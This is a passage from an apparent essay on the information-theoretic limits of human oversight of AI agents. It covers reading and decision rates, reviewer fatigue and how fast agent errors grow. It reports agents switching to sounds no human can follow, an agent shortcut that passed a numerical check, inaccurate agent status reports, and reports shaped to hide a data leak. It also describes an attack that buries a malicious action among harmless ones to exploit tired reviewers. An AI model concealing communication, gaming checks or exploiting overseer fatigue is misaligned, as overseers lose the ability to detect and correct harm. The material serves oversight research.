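Sending an alert only when an action is harmful avoids waiting for a block to fill, because the alert's arrival time identifies the action. But like Sahai's emergency signal, the alert has to be reliable, because the overseer can't tell a lost alert from a harmless action. With regular reports, a missing report at least shows that something has gone wrong with the channel.

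### Human feedback as a limited channel

Two recent papers use these tools to study how people train AI systems, and a third studies communication between agents in general. None models a person watching an agent live, so their results apply to oversight only where their assumptions hold.

*The Alignment Bottleneck* divides human feedback into two stages. A person forms an internal judgement H from what they want, U, and then expresses that judgement as visible feedback Y. The first stage has a *cognitive capacity* and the second an *articulation capacity*. By the data-processing inequality, Y can't carry more information about U than the smaller of these capacities. Feedback may be limited because the person has only a thumbs-up button to express a precise judgement, or because they have no time to form a judgement, even with a large text box to write in. Both capacities are defined for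 a given distribution of U, whereas Shannon capacity is the maximum over all input distributions.

Suppose the right answer is one of M equally likely possibilities and every wrong answer costs 1. If the feedback carries at most C bits, the average loss of any system that chooses an answer from it is at least:

1 − (C + 1)/log₂M

With 1,024 possible answers and 4 bits of feedback, the system is wrong at least half the time. Reducing the error rate to 10% requires at least 8 bits. The general version allows smaller losses, but every wrong answer must still incur a fixed minimum loss.

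*The Alignment Bottleneck* concludes that more training examples can't overcome this limit. This is true in its model because each example has a new target, about which the system receives one piece of feedback. If the target stays the same, information from a person's independent answers about it can add up. Three 4-bit answers could carry up to 12 bits, more than the 10 needed to identify one of 1,024 possibilities. An overseer can therefore accumulate information about a lasting condition, such as a wrong setting, by investigating it repeatedly, but can't do so for unrelated actions that they see only once each.

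The paper pairs this lower limit with an upper limit on a trained system's error. The upper limit is the error on the training data plus a penalty for the complexity of what the system learned. The paper uses the feedback channel's capacity to bound that complexity, but this bound grows in proportion to the number of examples, so the penalty doesn't shrink as data accumulates. Once the capacity exceeds about 2.9 bits per example, the penalty exceeds 1, the largest possible loss, and the upper limit excludes no possible error. In the example above, the lower limit requires 8 bits, so the upper limit would be uninformative. The two limits apply to the same error only if the training data come from the same mixture of targets and the training loss matches the true loss. The paper leaves measuring real people's capacities to future work.

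*Human Supervision as an Information Bottleneck* (Rodriguez Dominguez, 2026) proposes a theorem, *Human-Bounded Intelligence*, that a system trained only on human signals can't get below a certain error. It assumes that training works perfectly and that everything the system learns about the true target passes through the human signal. It also assumes that any system that fits the human signal best falls short of the best possible performance by at least a fixed amount. The error bound follows almost immediately from these assumptions, so whether it applies depends mostly on whether the last one holds.

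The limit doesn't hold for every kind of human error. If people mislabel 10% of cases at random, the rule that agrees best with their labels is still the correct one, and a system with enough data can learn it. If they all overlook the same kind of mistake, more labels don't help. Rodriguez Dominguez lists random noise, distorted preferences and lost meaning as sources of the limit, but independent noise alone need not cause it.

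One of the paper's six versions of the theorem uses the rate-distortion function. If the human signal carries C bits about the target and the system learns only from that signal, the system's average distortion D must satisfy R(D) ≤ C. The same reasoning applies to an overseer who reads a summary, but as a limit on training it doesn't account for what a system can learn by combining labels from many similar cases. According to another version, training on human preferences always gives a worse result if people's bias differs between possible behaviours, but this is false when the bias happens to favour the best behaviour.

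The experiments support the theorem only weakly. Rodriguez Dominguez trained three small models on a public set of human preferences to predict which of two answers people preferred. With human data alone, they were right 40% to 44% of the time. Adding scores from another language model raised this to between 44% and 47%. Random guessing would have given 50%, so these figures don't show where a limit on useful learning lies. In a separate series with more data, the human-only models improved from about 35–37% with 2,000 examples to 44–46% with 16,000. At 8,000 examples, all three did slightly better without the additional scores.

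A second test used pairs of correct and incorrect solutions to school mathematics problems. A score standing in for human judgement picked the correct solution 70% of the time. Giving half the weight to a second signal raised this to 98%, and three quarters or more raised it to 100%. But the second signal compared each solution with the answer key, so the result shows that a grader with the answers can identify the correct solution. In a similar test with computer programs, the second signal recorded whether each program worked. It was 100% accurate on its own, but combining it equally with the human-like score gave 48% accuracy, the same as the human-like score alone. Rodriguez Dominguez attributes this to how the experiment rescaled the two scores.

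The argument about independent sources carries over to live oversight. A bank statement or a test of the finished program can add information that an agent's own reports omit. As the programming experiment shows, the overseer also has to combine the sources so that this information can affect the decision.

### When the agent makes finer distinctions than the overseer

So far, the agent and the overseer have shared a list of possible actions and outcomes. Nixon (2026), in *Semantic Rate-Distortion for Bounded Multi-Agent Communication*, considers two agents with different amounts of memory, A and B, which observe the same history but can't make the same distinctions. Each groups together histories that it can't tell apart. If A has more memory, it divides the histories into smaller groups. Nixon calls the following quantity the *critical rate*, where N(A) and N(B) are the numbers of groups:

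R(crit) = log₂N(A) − log₂N(B)

To see why, suppose A distinguishes five groups and B only two. At least one of B's groups must contain three or more of A's. A one-bit message has only two values, so A must use the same message for at least two of those three groups. B can't tell them apart, even if A would act differently in each. Nixon proves that below this kind of limit, B's understanding of what A intends has some minimum average error, provided the groups occur often enough.

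In one small simulated environment, A distinguished 781 groups and B 289, which gives a critical rate of 1.43 bits per step. This is a worst-case figure that assumes the groups are used evenly. If some groups occur much more often than others, the relevant figure is the average uncertainty about A's group once B's is known. This was 0.29 bits per step when the agents acted at random, and 0.08 when they followed near-optimal strategies. These averages are lower because the groups are used unevenly, as in the example of the 1,000 actions, where labelling each action takes one bit but the average uncertainty is 0.0114 bits.

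The critical rate is also not a reliable estimate of how many bits are needed in practice. When Nixon demanded increasingly accurate understanding over longer runs, the tested protocol needed 5 to 12 bits per step, while the critical rates were 0.4 to 2.3. In RockSample, a standard test environment, exceeding the critical rate lowered B's error only from above 0.73 to 0.52. Giving B more memory helped much more than sending a more detailed message, lowering the error to 0.17 and then 0.11.

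Nixon applies the theory to people and AI by treating the AI as A and the human as B. The critical rate then applies to information the AI sends to the human, which includes an agent's reports to its overseer. Nixon also uses this rate to draw conclusions about training from human preferences, noting that a choice between two answers conveys at most one bit. But those choices go from the human to the AI, so applying the same limit to them requires a further argument.

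The sharper results also assume that B's actions don't affect what A observes. This may hold for someone who audits an agent's records, but not for someone who steers it, since each intervention changes what the agent sees next. Nobody can yet count the groups for a real person or a large AI model, so the theory can't yet be used to calculate a number of bits for an actual overseer.

Even such a count could greatly overstate what an overseer needs, because it would include distinctions that don't affect the outcome. Nixon calls this an open problem and suggests merging groups when the difference between them doesn't change the best action and has little effect on its value. That would require deciding how large a difference in value is worth reporting, which is the same decision as choosing a distortion measure and its tolerance.

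## How much information a human overseer can take in

An oversight channel that ends in a person can carry no more information than that person can take in and act on. In the results so far, the rate a task may require ranges from one bit every ten minutes for a slowly growing error to a million bits per second for someone who must personally judge 1,000 actions a second. Since the early 1950s, psychologists have measured how fast people can take in and act on information, mostly in experiments with lamps, keys and targets rather than AI agents.

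### Timing a choice

In 1952, Hick had people respond to between two and ten lamps that flashed in random order, with a separate response for each lamp. Their reaction time grew with the logarithm of the number of lamps. Hyman repeated the experiment a year later, expressed the uncertainty in bits, and found a straight line:

reaction time = a + b·H

Here H is the entropy of the choice, b is the extra time per bit, and a is the time a person needs even when there is nothing to choose. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024), a review of human information rates, puts the rate at about 5 bits per second, which makes b about 0.2 seconds per bit. Going from two equally likely lamps to eight adds two bits and therefore about 0.4 seconds.

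The fixed time matters to an overseer who makes many small decisions. If a is also 0.2 seconds, a yes-or-no choice takes 0.4 seconds, so the overseer processes only 2.5 bits per second. Hick's participants also had an easy job, since they didn't have to decide whether the lamp should have lit up.

Fitts found a similar law for movement in 1954. In its common modern form, the time to move a hand to a target of width W at a distance A is:

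movement time = a + b·log₂(A/W + 1)

The logarithm measures the difficulty of the movement in bits, by analogy with a noisy channel. A button 1 cm wide and 15 cm away has a difficulty of 4 bits. *Interactive Inference* (2025) describes b in Fitts's law as the average time per bit of difficulty. Fitts's practised participants reached 10 to 12 bits per second in short bursts. The rate depends on the device as well as the person. In *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse*, people reached 4.8 to 6.4 bits per second with a mouse, but less than 0.5 with a brain-computer interface, which turns body signals into commands.

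### Where the figure of ten bits comes from

Zheng and Meister searched existing studies and competition records for tasks with a clear measure of success, and did no new experiments. Caltech Magazine's *The Remarkably Slow Speed of Thought* reports that Zheng began the search because she didn't believe the first estimates. For each task, they estimated how many bits it takes to distinguish the action a person took from the others that would have changed the result, then divided by the time taken.

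For example, an advanced typist copies 120 words a minute, or ten characters a second at five characters a word. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so the typist's rate is about 10 bits per second. Small differences in how hard the typist hits a key don't count, because they don't change the text.

| Task | Basis of the estimate | Bits per second |
|---|---|---|
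| Memorising binary digits | 1,467 digits in five minutes | 4.9 |
| Typing English | 10 characters per second | 10 |
| Inspecting a Rubik's cube before solving it blindfolded | 65 bits in 5.5 seconds | 11.8 |
| Memorising a shuffled deck of cards | 226 bits in 12.74 seconds | 17.7 |
| Reading English | 28 to 45 characters per second | 28–45 |
| Speaking | recordings in 17 languages | 39 |
| Recognising objects | half a second of viewing | 30–50 |

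These rates differ by a factor of ten, so "about 10 bits per second" is an order-of-magnitude estimate. Zheng and Meister consider many of the individual estimates reliable to within a factor of two, but say the figure for speech is too high because it ignores much of the redundancy in language. They also estimate about 7 bits per second for top Tetris players, but their own assumptions give a higher rate. If a piece has 36 equally likely placements, each choice carries 5.2 bits, and 3.5 pieces a second makes 18 bits per second, which is still the same order of magnitude.

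Several of the figures come from world-record performances that lasted a few seconds or minutes. An ordinary reviewer halfway through a shift will probably be slower.

### Objections to the figure

In The Transmitter's *Explaining ‘the largest unexplained number in brain science’*, Meister argues that slow minds, rather than slow fingers, limit the typist, because people are about as slow when they only have to perceive. The record-holding cube solver spent 5.5 seconds looking and about 7.3 seconds moving. If movement were the bottleneck, looking should have taken a much smaller share of the total.

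A second difficulty is that the figure leaves out part of what people do. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, explains that turning one face of a cube involves grip, muscle coordination and touch, but the measure counts only the choice of turn. Similarly, a short sentence can convey a great deal to a listener who shares the speaker's language and history, because it only has to update what both already know. Jiang therefore argues that the figure captures the slowest and most compressed part of human behaviour. It is not known whether people also have a faster inner stream of plans or meanings that never reaches their actions.

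Zheng and Meister contrast the 10 bits per second with what the senses collect. One light-sensitive cone in the eye can transmit about 270 bits per second, and the six million cones in an eye about 1.6 billion. That is roughly 100 million times the typist's rate, but the two rates measure different things, since the cones' rate includes every difference they can signal and the typist's only those that affect the text. Meister defends the comparison because he wants to know how the brain selects the few bits it uses. Oversight depends on the bits that remain after that selection, so a sharper screen, which sends more bits to the eye, helps only if it changes what the overseer decides.

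The most substantial criticism is that the limit holds for deliberate thought but not for unconscious control of movement, which engages most of the neurons in the central nervous system. Sauerbrei and Pruszynski make this criticism in a published comment, summarised in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026). Sauerbrei told The New York Times (2024) that including the signals for this control would give a far higher rate, but he accepted the argument for the limit in conscious tasks.

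Stick balancing gives this criticism some support. The data-rate theorem implies that the novices in the section on delay needed at least 15 bits per second to keep their 56 cm stick up, if it could tilt in two directions. They didn't have to deliberate over each correction.

Zheng and Meister discuss unconscious processing mainly as a way of learning. They cite kittens raised among vertical stripes, whose brains adapted to seeing a 40-degree range of orientations instead of 180. Learning the new range perfectly takes only about two bits. The example answers people who think the brain silently stores vast amounts of visual detail, but it does not address Sauerbrei and Pruszynski's point about movement. For oversight, the critics' position is largely consistent with the original estimate, because deciding whether an agent's action is acceptable is deliberate work.

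Deliberate work is also serial. Zheng and Meister point out that people who face two competing tasks have to delay the second, and that even chess grandmasters consider one line of play at a time. An overseer watching five agents therefore has to divide one person's capacity among them.

### Reading speed and agent output

Much of what an overseer receives is text. Xie and Alanwar cite an average reading speed of 238 words a minute for non-fiction. With five characters a word and one bit a character, that is:

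238 × 5 × 1 / 60 ≈ 20 bits per second

Zheng and Meister's higher range of 28 to 45 characters a second comes from eye movements. A reader's gaze rests on one spot for 200 to 250 milliseconds and covers seven to nine letters. Skimming can reach about 60 characters a second, but readers understand less.

The figure of one bit per character applies to ordinary English prose, but logs can carry more or less. A random identifier written in hexadecimal carries four bits per character, and few people would take it in at reading speed. The thousandth copy of a standard status line carries almost no information.

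Even a simple task can generate a lot of text for an overseer to read. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a fieldwork report for Data & Society, cites a study in which researchers asked Magentic-One, a system of five cooperating agents, which two US cities where presidents were born are farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages, producing a log of 7,230 words, which takes about half an hour to read at 238 words a minute.

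At this speed, a person reads about four words a second. If a group of agents together wrote 100 words a second, they would produce an hour's reading in less than two and a half minutes. Adding agents would increase their output but not the reader's speed.

Programs can also act faster than people. According to Zheng and Meister, organisers of StarCraft tournaments let programs compete with people only if the programs are slowed to a rate humans can sustain. Professional players peak at about 1,000 actions a minute, though many of these are repeated presses for the same order.

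Agents also don't have to communicate in a form suited to people. Xie and Alanwar describe a demonstration from early 2025 in which two voice agents switched from English to modem-like sounds that no human listener could follow, after detecting that they were both AI. An overseer of such agents needs a translation before reading speed becomes a limit.

### Why bits of text are not bits of judgement

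Suppose the evidence about one action fills 200 words, which contain about 1,000 bits and take 50 seconds to read. If one action in a hundred is harmful, a perfect verdict of harmful or harmless carries 0.081 bits on average. The reviewer therefore reads at 20 bits per second but produces less than 0.002 bits of judgement per second.

Mixing up the two rates gives absurd results. Suppose that in the capacity claim, C > λb, C is the reading rate of 20 bits per second and b, the bits needed per action, is the 0.081 bits in the verdict. One person could then review 247 actions a second. If b is instead the 1,000 bits of evidence, one person could review 71 actions an hour, or about 36 if thinking about each action takes as long as reading about it.

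Laboratory estimates of the rate at which people process information are lower for decision-making than for reading. In *The Capacity of Cognitive Control Estimated from a Perceptual Decision Making Task* (2016), Wu, Dufford and colleagues varied how uncertain a stimulus was and how long people saw it, then examined how accuracy changed with the information rate. They estimated that cognitive control, the processes that select and prioritise information, has a capacity of 3 to 4 bits per second. Their task required only a quick perceptual decision, whereas someone checking a database command may have to look up what the table contains and who depends on it.

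People can also make only a limited number of distinctions in a single judgement. *Form and Function in Information for Visual Perception* gives an average of about 2.5 bits across many experiments in which people identified stimuli picked at random from a known set. That is enough to reliably tell apart five or six categories. A risk rating from 0 to 100 could in principle convey 6.7 bits, but if the same limit applied to risk ratings, which those experiments didn't test, most of the scale's precision would be noise.

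Even a correct average reveals little about a particular case. *Information Theory and Cognition* notes that Shannon and the psychologist Cronbach both warned against applying information theory too freely to other fields. The theory deals with whole collections of possible messages, but a person has to understand a specific one. A reader who takes in nearly every bit of a log may still miss the few letters that distinguish "delete the old backups" from "delete the only backups".

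### Attention over a long shift

These estimates come mostly from short tasks in which something happens all the time, whereas a reviewer of a fairly reliable agent rarely sees a harmful action. If one action in a thousand is harmful, a reviewer who checks 71 actions an hour will see a harmful one about once in fourteen hours of reading.

People gradually get worse at watching for rare signals, an effect psychologists call the *vigilance decrement*. In the 1940s, the psychologist Norman Mackworth asked people to watch a clock hand that moved in equal steps and occasionally made a double jump. They missed more of the jumps after the first half hour. Watchers may become less able to tell a signal from an ordinary event, or less inclined to report anything because signals are so rare.

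Either change reduces the information that reaches the rest of the system. Suppose one action in a hundred is harmful, and a fresh reviewer catches 90% of the harmful ones while wrongly stopping 1% of the others. On average, each decision removes 0.051 of the 0.081 bits of uncertainty about whether an action is harmful. If the catch rate falls to 60% with the same false alarm rate, each decision removes 0.028 bits. The reviewer reads the same number of words in both cases, so counting completed reviews would not reveal the difference.

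Mackworth's watchers looked for one simple signal, but reviewing an agent takes reading and reasoning, so we can't use his results to predict how an overseer's performance would decline with fatigue. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that human oversight can also introduce new errors and biases, as well as miss existing ones.

### A model of a tiring reviewer

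*Oversight Has a Capacity*, by the independent researcher Emre Turan, explores how fatigue could affect an approval system. Turan collected 125 actions that a coding agent might propose and labelled 42 as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as actions to block. He chose many difficult cases, including disguised commands and harmless ones that looked alarming. An automated guard used rules and a language model to give each action a risk score, and escalated every action that scored at or above a threshold. To catch every dangerous action, the guard also had to escalate nearly all the safe ones.

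Turan then tested whether reviewers would agree about what is risky. He used three language-model personas, one cautious, one pragmatic and one strict about compliance. Their Fleiss' kappa was 0.52, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The pragmatic persona called 87 actions safe and the cautious one 45. The majority verdict matched Turan's own labels 74% of the time.

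This shows that the labels depend on how much risk a reviewer accepts, but it doesn't measure disagreement between people. Turan gave the personas different attitudes to risk, so some disagreement was built in. Human reviewers might agree more or less than the personas did.

The fatigue result comes from a simulation. Turan assumed that a reviewer is perfectly reliable for the first C reviews, then loses two percentage points of reliability with each further review until it reaches 20%:

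r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02·max(0, ℓ − C))

Here ℓ is the number of reviews so far. With C = 25, the reviewer catches 60% of dangerous actions after 45 reviews and 20% after 65. The simulation counts a dangerous action as missed if the guard lets it through or the tired reviewer approves it.

| Reviews before fatigue (C) | Safest share to escalate | Dangerous actions missed at that share | Missed if everything goes to the reviewer |
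|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Safety therefore peaks below full escalation in all three cases. Once the reviewer starts to tire, each extra review lowers the reliability of the next ones by two percentage points. If ten dangerous actions are still to come before reliability reaches its floor, one extra review reduces catches by 0.2 on average. Escalating an action with a 10% chance of being dangerous adds at most 0.1 catches, so here it does more harm than good.

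The peak follows from the assumed curve, as Turan acknowledges. If C were 125 or more, the reviewer would never tire on this list, and escalating everything would be safest. The formula also has no term for rest, and it gives a fresh reviewer perfect accuracy, which no person has. The simulation shows that extra oversight can reduce safety if people tire in roughly this way. Locating the peak for real reviewers would require a study of people, which Turan proposes as the next step.

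In the same model, an attacker can exploit fatigue by hiding one malicious action among many harmless ones. If the guard escalates 88% of routine actions and C is 25, an attacker who adds 50 harmless actions gets the malicious one approved 40% of the time. If the guard escalates only 26%, the attacker needs more harmless actions, but the attack still works. It fails until there are about 100 harmless actions and reaches the maximum success rate of about 80% at around 250.

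### What reviewers do in practice

Evidence from people who use agents is consistent with some of this, but it doesn't provide a fatigue curve. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, a position paper, gathers reports of "approval fatigue", in which users keep approving an agent's requests but stop paying close attention. One study it cites found that experienced developers treated a coding agent's plan as a reliable guide to what the agent would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. The study also describes developers as mentally distant from the code they have to review, which makes even simple problems hard to find and fix.

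These shortcuts save a lot of reading and are reasonable as long as plans and tests are good evidence. They fail when an agent departs from its plan or when the tests don't cover the mistake. Self-reports can show that reviewers take these shortcuts, but not how often they miss a harmful action as a result, because a reviewer who missed something usually doesn't know it.

Passi and Singh observed more careful reviewers in a computational biology laboratory, where a team tests how well coding agents do ordinary research tasks. The team examines the agents' outputs and logs after each run instead of watching continuously, so these observations concern auditing rather than live approval. They also come from a single laboratory.

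In one task, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off. It was supposed to calculate an average for each fly and then average across the group, but it used one fly to represent all of them. That fly happened to move at nearly the group's average speed, so the result passed the numerical check. The team discovered the shortcut only when it reconstructed what the agent had done, and could not have found it by reading the numbers in the final output.

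Passi and Singh add that a highly reliable agent can be harder to oversee than an unreliable one, because its users become complacent. This is the vigilance problem again, since reviewers who see fewer failures have less reason to look closely.

The laboratory's lead researcher, called Ryo, could also check a great deal of data at a glance. When an agent had to classify a fly's leg movements, he looked at a graph of the positions of the left and right front legs. A walking fly alternates its legs, so the two lines should rise and fall in turn. If they don't, he knows something has gone wrong without reading the table of coordinates. But the graph can't reveal every mistake. Some programming languages number the first video frame 0 and others number it 1. An agent that confuses them attaches every label to the wrong frame, but the graph still looks right because the lines still alternate.

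## Does the theorem apply to AI agents?

Human cognitive control has an estimated capacity of 3 to 4 bits per second, so a person could in principle keep up with an error that doubles every second, which requires 1 bit per second. An error that doubles every ten milliseconds requires 100 bits per second, and an error that never grows requires none. The rate at which an overseer must take in information about an AI agent therefore depends on how fast the agent's errors grow.

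The capacity claim follows from the data-rate theorem if every consequential action enlarges existing errors. Suppose each action multiplies them by g, and the agent takes λ such actions per second. The errors then grow by λ·log₂g bits per second, and the theorem requires:

C > λ·log₂g

This is the capacity claim, C > λb, with b equal to log₂g. If each action enlarges errors by 1% and the agent takes 20 actions per second, the channel must carry at least 0.29 bits per second. Applying this to a real agent takes five premises:

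1. The agent's errors grow if nobody corrects them.
2. Only the overseer corrects them.
3. Everything the overseer needs to know must arrive while the agent acts.
4. Errors grow faster when the agent acts faster.
5. The reports are faithful.

False reports don't weaken the capacity claim, since they can only make the overseer's job harder. But if reports may be false, having enough capacity guarantees very little.

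The theorem also uses "losing control" in a narrow sense, to mean that an error grows without bound. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) quotes a broader definition from the International AI Safety Report, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". An agent's errors could grow without bound while somebody could still switch it off. Barrett and colleagues also trace loss of control to bad decision rules, wrong models of the process, faulty sensors and weak actuators, so a shortage of information is only one possible cause.

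### A half-life is not a doubling time

The best-known model of failure in long agent runs uses an exponential curve, which makes it easy to confuse with exponential growth. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, analysed results that the research organisation METR had collected on 170 tasks, mostly in software and machine learning. He proposed that an agent has a constant *hazard*, meaning the same chance of failing in each minute of work, provided it hasn't failed already. The minutes are those a human would need for the task. If an agent succeeds at half of all tasks of length H, its success rate at length t is:

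S(t) = 2^(−t/H)

Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded at about half of the tasks that take a person 59 minutes, so the statistical model predicts 25% success on tasks that take nearly two hours. It also predicts 80% success on tasks that take 19 minutes, whereas METR's estimate for 80% success is 15 minutes.

A hazard describes how likely an error is to have happened, while a doubling time describes how fast an existing error grows. Suppose 100 agents each have a 1% chance per minute of a fatal mistake. About ten will have failed after ten minutes and 45 after an hour, with failures slowing as fewer agents remain. If a fault instead started in one agent and the number affected doubled every minute, it would reach all 100 in seven minutes.

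An overseer needs little information to track failures that occur at a constant hazard rate. With a half-life of one hour, learning whether the agent failed in a given minute takes 0.09 bits. If a failed run produces nothing useful, finding out late wastes time but doesn't make the failure worse. The half-life also can't go directly into the data-rate theorem, because it is measured in human working time, and an agent may do an hour of human work in five minutes.

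### Whether errors compound in long runs

In February 2026, Ord gave up the assumption of a constant hazard in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepting an analysis by Gus Hamilton that fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve. In this curve the hazard is proportional to t^(k−1), where t is the elapsed time, so it is constant if k = 1, falls if k is smaller and rises if k is larger. Hamilton estimated k at about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for humans. At k = 0.6, the hazard drops by about a quarter each time the elapsed time doubles.

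However, a mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the same pattern, as Ord noted in a footnote to his first paper. Suppose half of the tasks carry a 10% risk of failure per hour and the other half 50%. The agent succeeds at 70% of one-hour tasks, 53% of two-hour tasks and 43% of three-hour tasks. The risk of failure seems to fall from 30% in the first hour to 24% in the second and 19% in the third, although the hourly risk within each task never changes. Zhao (2026) proved in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that no Weibull curve, and no curve of the kind METR fits, can rule out a hazard that rises within tasks.

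Running each task twice can help show whether the hazard changes within tasks. In the example, two runs of a one-hour task both succeed 53% of the time, as often as one run of a two-hour task. If the hazard rose within tasks, two short runs would both succeed more often than one run of twice the length. Zhao applied this comparison to METR's data and found no model with clear evidence of a falling hazard. In an older release of the data, runs from different batches pointed to a rising hazard for all five of the strongest models. In the newer release, the runs pointed to a rising hazard for nine of the ten strongest models when Zhao used all pairs of runs, but for none when he kept only tasks with measured human times.

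Zhao's result depends on assumptions that can't be checked with the data, including that difficulty varies as much among short tasks as among long ones. The result might also mean only that tasks get harder for agents faster than they get longer for people, which Zhao proposes to check by testing agents on the same task at several lengths. Even if the hazard rises, it need not rise exponentially. With k = 2, it grows in proportion to elapsed time, so each doubling takes longer than the last.

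Other benchmarks give mixed results. In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026), a constant chance of failure per step fitted best in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. In the other eight, success followed a threshold or cliff pattern, with strong models staying almost perfect until tasks reached a critical length. *Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) scored ten models on how much of each task they completed. In software engineering, the average score fell from 0.90 on the shortest tasks to 0.44 on the longest, but in document processing it fell only from 0.74 to 0.71.

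Wan, Nourian and colleagues (2026) found in *APIFlow-Bench* that agents completed chains of 20 subtasks at a rate 33 percentage points above the product of the success rates for the separate subtasks, which is the rate expected if errors were independent. This is evidence against simple compounding, but it is weaker than it looks because few subtasks depended on earlier ones. Successful runs typically needed only 14 calls for all 20 subtasks, so agents could skip much of the work included in the product.

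The clearest evidence that one error can cause others comes from Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. They gave models a list of words with a number for each and asked them to keep a running total as words arrived. They then altered the record of the models' earlier answers to contain a chosen share of mistakes. The more mistakes the record contained, the less accurate the models were at the hundredth turn, and this was true of larger models too. Models that reasoned before answering were largely unaffected.

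Sinha and colleagues' task also shows why errors can become more frequent without getting larger. If a model adds 7 instead of 5, the total stays wrong by 2 however many correct additions follow, like the clock in the section on the data-rate theorem. The error rate can rise to at most 100%.

*Capable but Unreliable* (2026) describes agents drifting at random from the sequence of steps that works, with less chance of recovery the further they drift. Random drift alone grows only with the square root of the number of steps, so an agent drifts ten times as far in 100 steps as in one. The falling chance of recovery is closer to instability, but it doesn't establish a doubling time. These single-agent studies support the view that long runs are riskier, but none measured an error that doubles at regular intervals.

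### Who else corrects the errors

Ord took the constant hazard as a sign that agents recover poorly from earlier mistakes. *AgentPerturb* (2026) altered the information that agents received and found that they often passed it on without verifying it or noticing the change. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes a run in which an agent sent a message to the wrong recipient and then reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. When the run ended after 22 minutes, an account renamed along the way had not been restored. That error lasted because nothing corrected it, but it didn't grow.

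Other agents succeed despite altered information, although *AgentPerturb* found that this can take much more computation. Compilers, tests and accounting checks also catch errors without an overseer. Suppose the faults in a program double every hour, and automated tests then remove 60% of them. The number of faults falls by a fifth each hour, and the data-rate theorem requires no information from the overseer. If the tests remove only 40%, the faults grow by 20% an hour, and the theorem requires 0.26 bits an hour, compared with one bit an hour without tests.

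This calculation assumes that the tests catch every kind of fault equally well. If they never catch one kind, that kind still doubles every hour and requires a full bit an hour, because removing other faults doesn't offset its growth.

Checking what an agent stores in memory can greatly improve its accuracy. In *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested an agent that answered questions about health records and used its past answers as examples. It was right 13% of the time when it stored every answer, 17% when it kept only its original examples, and 39% when a strict check decided which answers to store. The check compared answers with the correct ones, which would not normally be available. For an agent that classified network attacks, the corresponding figures were 60%, 60% and 63%, so errors in memory don't always do much damage.

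### What an overseer can know beforehand

A briefing written before the run can't include new disturbances, and a report that arrives afterwards is too late to prevent an irreversible action. *Regulating AI Agents* therefore treats real-time monitoring, with the power to override, as part of meaningful oversight. But an overseer also relies on much that they learned earlier.

Suppose an agent always follows one of 1,024 procedures, each described in 5,000 characters. An overseer who has studied them can learn which one the agent is following from a 10-bit number instead of about 5,000 bits of text. Telukunta and colleagues similarly want supervisors to work from models of the agents' intentions and permitted limits rather than from raw logs. They base this on the Conant–Ashby theorem, which they take to mean that a regulator must contain a model of what it regulates.

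Each time errors double, one bit of the overseer's knowledge of the starting state is used up. If errors double every minute, knowing the initial deviation ten bits more precisely therefore gives the overseer ten more minutes without reports. If they double every ten minutes, it gives 100. A run that ends before this knowledge is used up may need no reports at all, at least if new disturbances are small, but the data-rate theorem concerns runs that continue indefinitely. Knowledge of the rules by which errors grow doesn't get used up, and the theorem already assumes that the controller has it.

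Both kinds of knowledge fail when the situation changes. If the agent invents a new procedure, the list has no number for it, and a report that gives the nearest match is misleading. A change in frequencies can also push the messages past the channel's capacity, because an efficient code gives common events short messages and rare events long ones. If an agent takes 1,000 actions per second and one in 1,000 is harmful, a code designed for that share needs about 11.4 bits per second to mark the harmful ones. If the share rises to one in ten, the same code needs 998 bits per second, and even a code redesigned for the new share would need 469.

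Xiong and colleagues found a similar weakness in agents' memories, where records of past tasks sometimes resembled the current task but led to worse answers. This is only an analogy to an overseer's expectations, but in both cases nothing in the old knowledge shows that it no longer applies. The overseer needs some information during the run to check whether the briefing is still valid.

### When acting faster makes errors grow faster

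If each round of activity multiplies errors by a factor g greater than 1, the required data rate rises in proportion to the agent's speed, as it does for any unstable plant. If g is less than 1, a faster agent gets rid of its errors sooner.

Adding agents can increase g, because each error then has more places to spread. But something other than the agents may determine how fast errors spread. If a shared memory updates only once a night, an error can pass through it only once a night, however fast the agents work.

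Agents that change their own methods are harder to predict. Eslami and Yu (2026), in *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems*, show that stability depends on the combination of how fast an agent adapts, how often it switches strategy and how long its decisions take. For example, suppose an agent controls a system with two errors, x and y. Under one strategy, x becomes x/2 + 2y and y becomes y/2 at each step, and under the other, x and y swap roles. Either strategy alone eventually removes both errors, and so does switching every ten steps, but switching at every step multiplies them by about 4.5 every two steps.

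The agent takes the same number of steps in both cases, so its rate of action can't explain the difference. An overseer of such an agent may learn more from how often the agent changes strategy than from how many actions it takes.

### Bad luck and misleading reports

The data-rate theorem already covers worst-case disturbances. The interval calculation assumed only that each disturbance lies within a range of width W. It still works if an opponent sees everything and chooses the worst value in that range at every step, because the encoder then measures the result and reports it truthfully, and the opponent can't change the report.

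Suppose an agent that shapes its own reports can produce the same report whether or not it has leaked customer records. An overseer who sees only this report must respond the same way in both cases, so they will either miss a leak or raise a false alarm. A longer report doesn't help if it is also the same in both cases. The report carries no information about the leak, even though the channel's capacity hasn't changed. Capacity is the most information a channel can reliably carry, but the agent decides what to send through it.

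An agent can produce an unfaithful report without deceit. In *AgentPerturb*, the agents that passed on altered information showed no sign of having noticed the change. Separate software can record an agent's commands and payments where the agent can't edit them, which makes the premise more plausible for those actions. But such a log doesn't show whether a payment should have been made.

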